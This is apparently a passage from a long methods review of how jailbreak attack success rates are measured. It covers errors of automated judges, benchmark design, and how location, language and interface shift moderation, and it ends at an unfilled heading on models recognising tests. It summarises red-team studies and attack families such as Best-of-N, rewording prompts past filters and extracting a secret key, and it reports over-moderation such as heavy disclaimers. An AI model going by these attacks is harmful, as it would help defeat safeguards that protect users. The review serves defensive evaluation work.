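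Pal assumed these error rates and didn't measure them on the study's own replies. On a public validation set, judges of this type wrongly flag about 12% of failed jailbreaks as successes. That figure can't apply here, since a judge with so many false alarms would have flagged far more than 1.8% of the strong models' replies. Pal's explanation is that easy refusals are much harder to misjudge than borderline answers. This is a good reason not to borrow a judge's error rates from another dataset.

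The assumptions changed one of Pal's findings. Before correction, the templates multiplied the odds of success about tenfold on small models and sevenfold on large ones. After correction, they multiplied the odds about thirteenfold on both. The broader finding that small models are easier to jailbreak depended less on the assumptions. Even when Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the ASR, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

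Measuring such low error rates takes more checking than most studies do. In Pal, one person rechecked about 80 replies per model. Even if all 80 had been failed jailbreaks and the judge had flagged none of them, the judge's true false positive rate could still have been as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1.8% would take about 165 failed jailbreaks with none flagged.

### What audits of judges have found

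*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the 2026 audits discussed here. The researchers took 100 requests at random from HarmBench and tested them on four open-weight models, both unaltered and with four attacks. People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. Each labeller first passed a ten-question quiz, and when the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

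They compared four automated judges with these ratings on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both). The HarmBench judge scored 45% on replies from Llama 3.1 8B to unaltered requests and 58% on replies from a larger Gemma model to the same kind of request. Changing a judge's threshold didn't solve the problem, because the judges were poor at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones. Combining judges didn't solve it either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Averaging website rankings similarly leaves the errors that all the rankings share.

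"Coin flip" is too harsh a description of judges in general, though. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so accuracy across all replies would presumably be higher. It also means the study can't measure how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The paper lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those percentages should be swapped. If the counts are right, roughly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

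False alarms affected some attacks more than others. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one of the comparisons, it had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest afterwards. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. For single replies, this gives TPR × α, a cautious lower estimate because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. For attacks with many attempts, they recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, since several are less likely to all be false alarms.

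*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, with a judge that agreed with human labels on 97% of replies. The team applied eleven jailbreaks to 60 malicious questions, collected replies from GPT-4o mini, removed the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining replies by hand. The judge first removes material unrelated to the original question, such as a story the jailbreak wrapped around it, and then decides whether what is left answers the question. The result is encouraging, but the replies all came from one model, and the same team defined success, labelled the data and designed the judge.

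The two audits also define success differently. Schwinn and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it gives some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. They also count malicious code that wouldn't run, if the reply was an attempt to comply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues require a complete, clear and relevant answer. A judge that marks half-finished instructions as a success would therefore be right by the first audit's labels but wrong by the second's. The wider literature is also inconsistent. Seven jailbreak studies that *JailMeter* compares variously looked for refusal phrases, direct answers, clarity, harmfulness, or breaches of Meta's or OpenAI's policies.

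### How security researchers check a classifier

In security measurement, researchers usually know the right answer for some cases. To check a scanner that identifies outdated software, they can install an old version on their own server and see what the scanner reports. They can also draw random samples of the machines it flagged and of those it didn't, and inspect both by hand. The second sample shows what the scanner missed, which Schwinn and colleagues couldn't measure. The Heartbleed team had no such sample and estimated its misses from repeated scans.

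Anyone can check whether a certificate has expired by comparing two dates, and can verify its signature with the issuer's public key. It is a little harder to tell from a version number whether software has a flaw, since some Linux distributions fix flaws without changing the number, but a test on the machine can settle the question. By contrast, researchers have to agree on what "harmful compliance" means before they can measure it.

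Once researchers have a definition, they can also create known cases for testing a jailbreak judge. Nikolić and colleagues, whose work *JailMeter* discusses, trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then tested whether jailbreaks recovered the correct answers. Answers to maths problems are easy to verify, but a model's behaviour with forbidden maths may be a poor predictor of how it handles real malicious requests.

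*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Arp, Quiring and colleagues, describes ten pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning, including inaccurate labels, unsuitable baselines and misleading performance measures. They found at least three in each of the 30 papers they examined from leading security conferences, so having facts to check results against evidently doesn't guarantee that researchers will check them well.

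Several of the pitfalls have close counterparts in jailbreak research. In one of Arp and colleagues' case studies, the data for a detector of malicious Android apps included harmless apps mostly from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from elsewhere, so the detector could do well by learning where an app came from. A jailbreak judge can similarly respond to tone instead of content. Schwinn and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. In another of Arp and colleagues' case studies, a simple statistical rule detected a botnet's traffic better than an elaborate set of neural networks. Asking the plain question 50 times is a similarly simple baseline that can outperform an elaborate jailbreak.

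The choice of performance measure can also hide a bad judge. Xu and colleagues score judges partly by the difference between the judge's ASR and the one people would give. Suppose a judge catches 80% of successes and counts 20% of failures as successes. On a model with a true rate of 50%, its mistakes cancel and it reports 50%, even though one verdict in five is wrong. On a model with a true rate of 10%, the same judge reports 26%. Xu and colleagues are therefore right to measure agreement on individual replies too. False alarms make up a larger share of reported successes when real successes are rarer, which is a particular problem for classifiers that search for misuse in ordinary traffic.

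### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to establish a shared protocol. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Testers run a standard set of safety prompts on a model, then run the same prompts again with a standard set of jailbreaks applied. The drop in the safety score is the "resilience gap". The same judge assesses both runs, so a change of judge can't cause the drop.

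MLCommons tested 39 models and found none whose score under attack matched its ordinary safety rating. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports the results without naming the models, so outsiders can't compare the scores with other tests of the same models.

Giving every model the same prompts, attacks and judge avoids many failures of conceptual coherence. It doesn't ensure measurement validity, because the judge can err at different rates with and without the attacks. If a model never complies, but the judge wrongly counts as compliance 2% of its ordinary refusals and 10% of its odd replies to prompts in code, the attacks will appear to raise the success rate by eight points although they achieved nothing.

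The benchmark's developers, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, came to a similar conclusion in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026). They decided against releasing comparative scores at that stage because they didn't know how reliable the judge was for each type of attack, and wrote that publishing results "would risk misleading interpretation". Instead, they published a classification that puts each prompt in exactly one category based on how it works, for example by changing the wording, encoding the text or setting up a role-play. For the next release, they want the judge's reliability checked separately for each family of attacks.

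This is slower than publishing a ranking, but it follows from the formula. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same recommendation and add that testers should report a judge's performance separately for each model. The classification also makes the benchmark's conditions clearer by showing which attacks it includes. But it covers only attacks in a single English message, not longer conversations.

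### When a rate isn't needed

Red teamers don't need an attack success rate when they only want an "existence proof", Chouldechova and colleagues' term for an example of what a model can be made to do. The number of attempts, whether one or 10,000, then matters only as a measure of effort.

An existence proof still needs success criteria and a sound judgment of whether the reply meets them. Schwinn and colleagues found that a single flagged reply from Best-of-N was weak evidence that the attack had broken the model. A claim based on one reply is much easier to verify than a rate based on thousands, because an expert can read the one reply closely, while a large benchmark has to rely on an automated judge.

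The requirements apply again when somebody uses such examples to rank models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) below an estimated $14,000. Cost is a more natural unit than a percentage for a determined attacker, and it accounts for repeated attempts, which a percentage hides. But the cost depends on what counts as reliable help and on how good the testers are, so two models' costs are comparable only if the definition and the testers' skill were the same for both.

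## Can the same measurement be repeated months later?

An attack success rate (ASR) describes one model at one time. To find out whether a safeguard has improved, or whether websites have become more secure, researchers need a longitudinal study, which repeats the same measurement over time. If the results differ, they have to be able to rule out a change in their own method as the cause.

In a longitudinal web study, a crawler visits a list of pages on a schedule, such as once a week. The researchers keep its settings fixed and log whatever could affect the result, including the browser version, how long the crawler waits for each page, and whether it scrolls or clicks. They also store the pages, so that anyone can analyse them again with a corrected script or a new question. The browser version can't stay fixed for years, because an old browser eventually stops working properly on many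 sites. When the team updates it, they can run the old and new browsers side by side for one round to see how much of any change in the results comes from the update.

### How well do web studies repeat?

Other teams can repeat a study only if they know how it was set up. In *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies*, Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues (2023) checked 117 papers from leading conferences against 18 criteria, such as naming the crawler and listing the pages. The papers met 42% of the criteria, and in half of all cases the information was missing entirely. Almost a third didn't name their crawling software, and 73% didn't provide a full list of pages. About 63% were based on a single measurement.

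To see whether such details matter, Demir and colleagues visited the same 8,883 sites with 24 setups, which combined four browser configurations, three regions and two levels of simulated user activity. They made about 4.5 million page visits in total. Simulating user activity increased the number of tracking requests by 35%. Security policies depended much less on the setup. Of the pages that sent a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where a page may load code from, 93% sent an equivalent one to every setup.

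The team also repeated one measurement daily for twelve days. The number of tracking requests ranged from 58,951 to 80,274, but the number of distinct tracking domains varied by only 3.5%. A study that counted requests on one day in March and one day in September could therefore report daily noise as a large trend. A study of which companies track people would be much less prone to this error.

### Using archived pages

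Public archives store old web pages, so researchers can sometimes study past versions of sites they never crawled. Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues (2023), in *You Call This Archaeology?*, tested how reliable these copies are. The Internet Archive had a copy from within six weeks of a target date in July 2022 for 3,713 of 5,000 popular sites. It had recent copies of about 55% of a sample of sites spread across the top million, while the next best archive had 7%.

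In April 2023, Hantke and colleagues crawled 20,000 popular sites and compared the results with archived copies from about the same day. They looked at security headers, which are instructions a site sends to the browser along with a page. In the crawl from the US, 6,412 sites used at least one of these headers, and for 7% of them the live and archived versions led to different conclusions about the site's security. Many of the mismatches had simple causes, such as a redirect to a different address, and 93 sites withheld headers from the archive's crawler. The differences remained unexplained for 81 sites (1.3%). The researchers recommend combining several archived copies from within a few days, because a single copy often lacks a header that the site normally sends.

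A search of the archived pages' text also suggested that tracker-free sites were becoming more common. Hantke and colleagues suspected that the search was missing trackers that pages load through scripts, so they opened archived pages in a real browser. Because the archive limits download speed, they could compare only 2,026 sites. The browser found trackers on 95% of them in 2016 and 92% in 2022, while the text search found them on 74% and 73%. The text search's figure was therefore about 20 percentage points too low in both years. A constant error like this matters little when measuring change over time, but an error that varies between rounds can look like a trend. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a crawler and a file format that record a page's behaviour in the browser as well as its text.

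### A year of jailbreaks from forums and websites

The closest counterpart in AI is *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of the jailbreaks that people shared online during ChatGPT's first year. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Going mainly by users' own tags, they classed 1,405 as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

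Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, while 28 others kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. Until August 2023, at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, but from September, more than 75% came from prompt-sharing websites. Jailbreaks typically reached websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took 109 days, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public sites. A collection of public prompts can therefore lag well behind what attackers are using.

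Some of the sources stopped supplying new prompts during the study. JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on jailbreaks, stopped updating after May 2023, and the last prompt from one of the Discord servers dates from April. The researchers also had to switch Reddit archives partway through. The shift towards websites is probably real, but much of it comes from a single site, FlowGPT, which supplied 405 of the jailbreaks. With so few sources, the trend depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked and which stayed active.

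#### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreak prompts kept working. They grouped the prompts by similarity and took five from each of the 11 largest groups, 55 in total. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted, asked each combination five times, and ran the test on three snapshots (fixed versions) of GPT-3.5.

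| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Questions without a jailbreak | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

On the November snapshot, about 71% of the prompts had an ASR below 10%. That percentage matches 39 of the 55 tested prompts, so it shouldn't be read as a result for all 1,405.

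This may be a smaller improvement in safety than it looks, because GPT-3.5 still answered the plain questions (first column) about as often as before, though many of them weren't very harmful to begin with. By November, it was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than one asked directly. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions such as 1 + 1 into the prompts that had stopped working, the model refused those too, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text, whatever the question. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard, and found that rewording the prompts raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. They also found three prompts from smaller groups that still worked more than 80% of the time.

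#### Did anyone continue the series?

Shen and colleagues planned to update the collection twice a year. Three later projects study related data, but none repeats the crawl. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) pooled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 existing sources into a much larger database, but it doesn't follow the same forums over time. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reuses the original 1,405 prompts to train and test detectors. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks which jailbreaks dominated during 2023, but it infers their popularity from votes on JailbreakChat, using a simple model of how people choose a prompt, and doesn't record what anyone sent. The best evidence on how shared jailbreaks change over time is therefore still from 2023, when models were far weaker than today's.

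### Why models are harder to measure twice

A crawler can usually return to a website even if the page has changed. With a commercial model, the provider may update the model but keep the same name. The provider can also add or adjust a filter outside the model, which changes the answers even though the model is the same. Because replies are partly random, two rounds of measurement will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, so researchers need to try each prompt several times per round.

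Old versions also disappear. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2026) tested both snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI still offered, and neither was the March or June version from Shen and colleagues' study. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the measurements in the first two rows of the table above, and no public archive holds a copy of the model.

#### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Many researchers make the problem worse by not recording which model they tested. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software flaws. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls:

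- training data from the internet that nobody checked for tampering
- labels written by a model that nobody checked
- test data that leaked into training
- training on text written by other models
- models that rely on irrelevant clues
- inputs too long for the model, which get cut off
- results that depend on one wording of the prompt
- conclusions about models that nobody tested
- too little detail to identify the model

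Every paper had at least one pitfall, in full or in part, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model. It affected 53 papers fully and nine partly, and none of them discussed it.

Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the exact version matters. They gave each model a secret key, told it not to reveal the key, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the next release revealed it in 16.1%. The three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.8% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

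For open-weight models, the researchers varied the quantization, which means storing the model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 18% of attempts at full precision and 70% at two bits. Two different 4-bit versions of the same model leaked it in 15% and 58% of attempts. But one version of Llama 2 leaked the key less often at two bits (1.6%) than at full precision (6.1%), so there is no simple correction for quantization. Leaking a key isn't the same as giving harmful help, and the effect on ordinary jailbreaks might be larger or smaller. Still, the model's name alone is clearly not enough information to repeat a test.

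#### The judge can change too

If the judge is a commercial model, it can also change between rounds. In another of Evertz and colleagues' experiments, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of hateful posts and a later one caught 41%, because the later version applied a stricter definition of hate. A similar change could have affected the results of a jailbreak study that used GPT-4 as its judge, without the researchers noticing.

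Changing the scoring method between rounds could move the attack success rate more than most real improvements in safety would. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged their results over eight attacks and three models, the rate was 68% by the phrase search, 27% by the AI judge and 20% by the trained classifier. A team that replaced the phrase search with the classifier would see the rate fall by 48 percentage points with no change in the models. The best protection is to store every reply, as web researchers store pages, so that the team can rescore the old replies if the method has to change.

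### Had ChatGPT got worse?

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. That summer, people disputed what this difference between the versions meant, and many took it as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither result showed that the model could distinguish primes from other numbers. The original study had also reported that GPT-4's code had become much less likely to run, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure.

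In both cases the model's behaviour had changed, while the tests gave no good evidence that its capability had. The change still mattered to anyone whose software relied on the old format, but finding that a model gives a different default answer is very different from finding that it has become worse at maths.

Jailbreak studies need the same distinction. A lower ASR could mean that a model refuses more, or that it tries to help and fails. Huang and colleagues, who developed the JailMeter judge, found that smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave off-topic replies, which didn't make them safer in any useful sense. A simple check is to put harmless questions of similar difficulty inside the same jailbreaks. If the model answers those well but not the harmful ones, it is probably refusing. If it fails at both, it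 may lack the ability, or it may be rejecting the jailbreak text itself, as GPT-3.5 did. Reading a few replies will usually show which.

### Three reasons why a success rate falls

Even a real increase in the model's refusals has at least three possible explanations. The developer may have improved the safeguards in general, so new attacks fail too. It may have blocked only the published prompts, so the same trick still works in other words. Or the old tricks may no longer work in any wording, but attackers may have moved on to others.

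Studies that rerun old attacks can't easily tell these apart. Huang and colleagues tried 11 published jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell on newer models. They attribute this to better safety training, which is plausible, but the newer models' developers could also have read about the attacks before release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers couldn't reproduce some published success rates. The reasons they suggest include differing criteria for success, attacks that were several years old, and attacks that work mainly on the model they were designed for.

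More recent tests show that a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of fixed attacks almost never worked on either model, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies sometimes did. The testers also tried two of the types of attack on the newer Fable 5.1. Across those two types, 8.2% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5, so the newest model was the least robust of the three. No one would have expected this from the near-zero results of fixed attacks on the two older models.

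### A design that separates the causes

A longitudinal jailbreak study could separate these explanations with three components:

- **A frozen panel** is a set of jailbreak prompts that never changes. The researchers also write a reworded copy of each prompt and keep the copies private.
- **A refreshed panel** is a new set of prompts for each round, which the researchers collect by the same rules and with the same effort every time.
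- **An archived control** is an open-weight model that the team stores together with the software that runs it, at a recorded level of quantization. Since the control can't change, any change in its results must come from the prompts or the judge.

All the prompts carry the same harmful requests, and the team tests through the same account, interface and location in every round.

The table shows the results each explanation would produce. **All the numbers are invented.** In every case, the success rate on the frozen panel falls from 60% in January to 20% in October, so a study with only a frozen panel couldn't distinguish the explanations.

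| | Commercial model: frozen | Commercial model: reworded | Commercial model: refreshed | Control: frozen | Control: refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 56% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| October, if safeguards improved in general | 20% | 19% | 21% | 70% | 69% |
| October, if the developer blocked the exact prompts | 20% | 54% | 59% | 70% | 71% |
| October, if the attacks are outdated | 20% | 18% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
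| October, if the judge became stricter | 20% | 19% | 20% | 23% | 23% |

Real results would probably be a mixture. Suppose the October rates on the commercial model are 20% for the frozen panel, 36% for the reworded copies and 48% for the refreshed panel, and the control hasn't moved. The refreshed panel fell by 12 points, which is a rough estimate of the general improvement. The reworded copies fell by 20, so another 8 points come from old tricks going out of date. The frozen panel fell by 40, and the remaining 20 points come from blocking the exact text. It would be true to report that the frozen panel's ASR had dropped by two thirds, but less than a third of that drop would reflect broader protection.

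The arithmetic assumes that the effects simply add up, and it needs large panels. With 200 prompts in each, the 12-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the 8-point estimate has one of about 14, so it could easily be zero. With 1,000 prompts, the margins shrink to about 4 and 6. (These margins treat the rounds as independent samples. Using the same frozen prompts each time should make them somewhat smaller.)

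The choice of frozen prompts can also distort the trend. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* used the versions of each attack that had the highest success rates on the models it evaluated. This makes sense for a stress test, but in a longitudinal study it would create a false decline, because some of those versions scored high partly by chance and would do worse the next time. Choosing prompts at random avoids this. The team could also choose prompts based on one set of replies and take its January figures from another.

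The refreshed panel is the hardest part to get right. People mostly share jailbreaks that work, so prompts from forums could keep a high success rate even if finding a working jailbreak had become ten times harder. The researchers should record how many candidates they tried and how long they took to find ones that worked. They also need a rule for replacing dead sources, such as always using the five most active forums, or the panel will shrink as Shen and colleagues' sources did.

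An old open-weight model is an imperfect control because new jailbreaks may depend on abilities it lacks. Those jailbreaks would fail on it and look weaker than they are. The team can add a newer control every year and run it alongside the old one for a few rounds. When a provider announces that it will retire a commercial model, the team can likewise test the old and new versions in the same week, with the same prompts and judge, to compare them directly before the old version is gone.

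## Does the answer depend on who seems to be asking?

Using the same account, interface and location every time keeps the rounds of a long study comparable, but someone elsewhere might still get different answers. Network researchers use the term "vantage point" for the place, network, account or interface they measure from, and websites often vary with it. A site may show a cookie banner only to European visitors, or send different pages to phones and laptops. Some sites also cloak, showing suspected crawlers something different from what ordinary visitors see. A phishing site, for example, may send a harmless page to anyone connecting from a security company's network.

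### Crawlers and people see different websites

In *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (2020), Zeber, Bird and colleagues compared a crawler with about 52,000 Firefox users who agreed to share their browsing data. In July and August 2019, the users made 30 million site visits, and the crawler, running in a Google data centre, loaded about 102,000 pages. On a typical popular site, the crawler's browser contacted 11.6 outside domains and a user's browser contacted 4.5. For known tracking domains, the figures were 6.1 and 1.9, so a study that relied on the crawler would have overstated tracking about threefold.

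The crawler did well at measuring how common browser fingerprinting is. It and the users encountered fingerprinting scripts on about 12% of popular sites, with differences of at most one percentage point. But for most types of script, the domains serving them to the crawler and those serving them to users overlapped by only 30–40%.

Sites that treat crawlers differently from people may explain only part of the gap in tracking. The crawler started every visit with an empty browser, while people's browsers held cookies and stored files from earlier visits. Some variation is also random. When Zeber and colleagues ran 15 identical crawlers on one machine at the same time, the outside domains they contacted overlapped by about 90%. Researchers need to know how much identical crawlers differ before attributing a difference to the vantage point.

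Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, tried to isolate the causes. They visited 25,000 popular sites from a university, a home connection and Amazon's cloud. On each network they used both a standard automated browser, which is easy to recognise as a bot, and one disguised as an ordinary desktop browser. All six visits to a site nearly always began within a second of each other, and the team repeated the whole crawl three times.

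On the home connection, about 19% of advertising and tracking domains consistently got at least about 1.4 times as many requests from one browser as from the other. The paper's introduction describes this as the standard browser missing up to 19% of these domains, which is misleading because only about half of them (9.8%) got more requests from the disguised browser, while the rest (8.9%) got more from the standard one. The network mattered less, with about 8% of the domains showing a difference between home and cloud. Only 72 sites consistently refused to load from the cloud but loaded from the other networks.

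The "realistic" visitor in this experiment was still a crawler, so the differences between a standard crawler and a person are probably larger than those it measured, as Jueckstock and colleagues point out. Their method is worth copying because they changed one thing at a time and made all the visits at once.

### Location and language in AI models

Location can't affect a language model in the way it affects a website, because the text a model receives doesn't include the sender's network address unless the provider adds it. Location can still matter if the provider tells the model where the user is, applies a different filter in some countries, or refuses service there. Language can affect the model directly because it is part of the text the model processes.

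Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, applied network research methods to this question. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other unsafe topics, and translated them into 13 languages. They then tested 15 models on a selection of these prompts and collected over 700,000 replies. They ran some of the models on their own servers and queried the others through virtual private networks (VPNs), which relayed the traffic through servers in 12 countries. They counted both outright refusals and "soft moderation", such as evasive answers and heavy disclaimers.

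The paper's headline result is that moderation rates differed by up to 60% in relative terms across locations. Its example, soft moderation in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones, instead compares languages, with each rate averaged over all locations. These figures also leave out refusals, which were most common in German (13.3%). With both kinds of moderation included, the gap is smaller, at 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu.

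The researchers sent each selected statement in every language from every location where a model was available, so they could compare locations with the mix of languages held constant. In their conference slides, they summarise the results more cautiously than in the abstract, describing the impact of location as small, that of language as large, and that of the question and the model as the largest.

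However, location was confounded with the choice of model. Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. The researchers could reach Claude, Grok and DeepSeek from Russia, but not the GPT or Gemini models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall moderation rate of any model (38.4%) and GPT-4.1 the lowest (20.6%). An average that includes Claude and leaves out GPT-4.1 will be higher even if each model behaves the same in every country. Only Cuba and Iran didn't differ significantly from Russia, and DeepSeek was the only commercial service available in those two countries. Lipphardt and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for which models were available in each country.

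Comparisons within a single model avoid the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics over 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This is better evidence that location can matter, but it is one of the most variable of many cases. The team also drew up to half of the statements in each group at random, so the lists may have differed between countries, and they didn't repeat queries to average out chance.

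Language can matter a great deal even when location hardly varies. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked Microsoft's Copilot 100 questions about the 2024 European and US elections in ten languages, using a Dutch network address wherever they could. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English and 23% in Greek. The blocking apparently came from a separate layer on top of the model. Three months later, the blocking rate in English had fallen from about 90% to 30% without any announcement.

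Copilot blocked less in Greek than in English, but the 15 models moderated more in Zulu than in German. Safeguards are therefore not always weaker in less common languages, so testers need to test in each language they want to know about.

The moderation rates in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* aren't jailbreak success rates. Many of the statements it uses express hateful opinions without asking for anything, and a reply that politely disagrees can count as soft moderation. Such replies may matter to someone studying access to information, but they give a jailbreak tester little evidence about whether the model would help with a crime.

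### Does the exit city change jailbreak success?

Pal varied only the location. The experiment sent the same English jailbreak prompts through VPN servers in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin, with three runs per city. For the three models that worked from all five cities, the success rates were:

| Model | Lowest city | Highest city |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.8% (San Francisco) | 33.7% (Moscow) |
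| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% (Mumbai) | 51.2% (Moscow) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.4% (Berlin) | 14.6% (Moscow) |

To check whether these gaps could be due to chance, Pal shuffled the city labels 5,000 times and measured how far apart the city averages were each time. For every model, at least 18% of the shuffles produced a spread as large as the real one, so the test detected no effect of location.

The test could easily have missed a difference between cities. It could reliably detect one only if a single city differed from the others by about five to eight percentage points. DeepSeek's average success rate was about 12%, so a shift of five points would be a relative change of more than 40%. Russia's moderation rate in the larger study was only 3.2 points above average, and this test would probably have missed a difference of that size, so the two results are compatible.

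The providers may also not have known where the prompts came from. Pal reached all three models through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to a company hosting the model and doesn't document whether it passes on the client's location. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was called directly. It had success rates of 9.4% from Tokyo, 10.1% from Mumbai and 8.8% from San Francisco, but it was unavailable from Berlin and unreliable from Moscow. Three similar rates from one model are weak evidence that location doesn't matter.

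Moscow had the highest rate for all three of the other models. If location had no effect, the same city would rank first for all three about 4% of the time. Pal noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it justifies a new test but shouldn't count as a finding. A better test would call providers directly and compare each prompt's outcome across cities, which removes the variation between easy and hard prompts.

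### The website and the API

Most people use a chatbot through its website or app, while most researchers use the API, which lets programs send requests. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the website with the API for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for ChatGPT with GPT-5. They sent 100 sensitive statements to each model through each interface, making all the requests from California within one week in October 2025. Bot protection blocked their attempts to automate the websites, so they pasted in those prompts by hand.

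Two of the human authors, working together, and two AI judges then compared each pair of replies to decide which was more heavily moderated. The table shows the number of statements out of 100. The remaining pairs were moderated equally or not at all.

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
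| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. The direction is the same in every row, but the human and GPT-4o counts are close enough that chance could explain the difference. If the two interfaces were equally restrictive, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time. Only Claude's verdicts show a clear difference, but Claude agreed with the humans on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier that labelled each reply individually reversed the result for Gemini, flagging 89% of the API's replies and 78% of the website's.

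The interfaces did differ in reply length. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were about a third longer through the API. Differences this large suggest that the companies use different instructions or settings for the two, and either could affect safety. Researchers therefore shouldn't present a jailbreak result from an API as a result for the website, even when the model has the same name. A comparison of the two would be more convincing if it included several replies per prompt.

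*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* similarly compares DeepSeek's API with a copy on the researchers' own servers, but its abstract and detailed results conflict. According to the abstract, the local copy gave more softly moderated replies. In the detailed results, the API gave more, at 26.8% compared with 23.2% for the local copy. The detailed figures are probably correct, and would fit an extra filter or different instructions on DeepSeek's side.

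### When a model recognises the test

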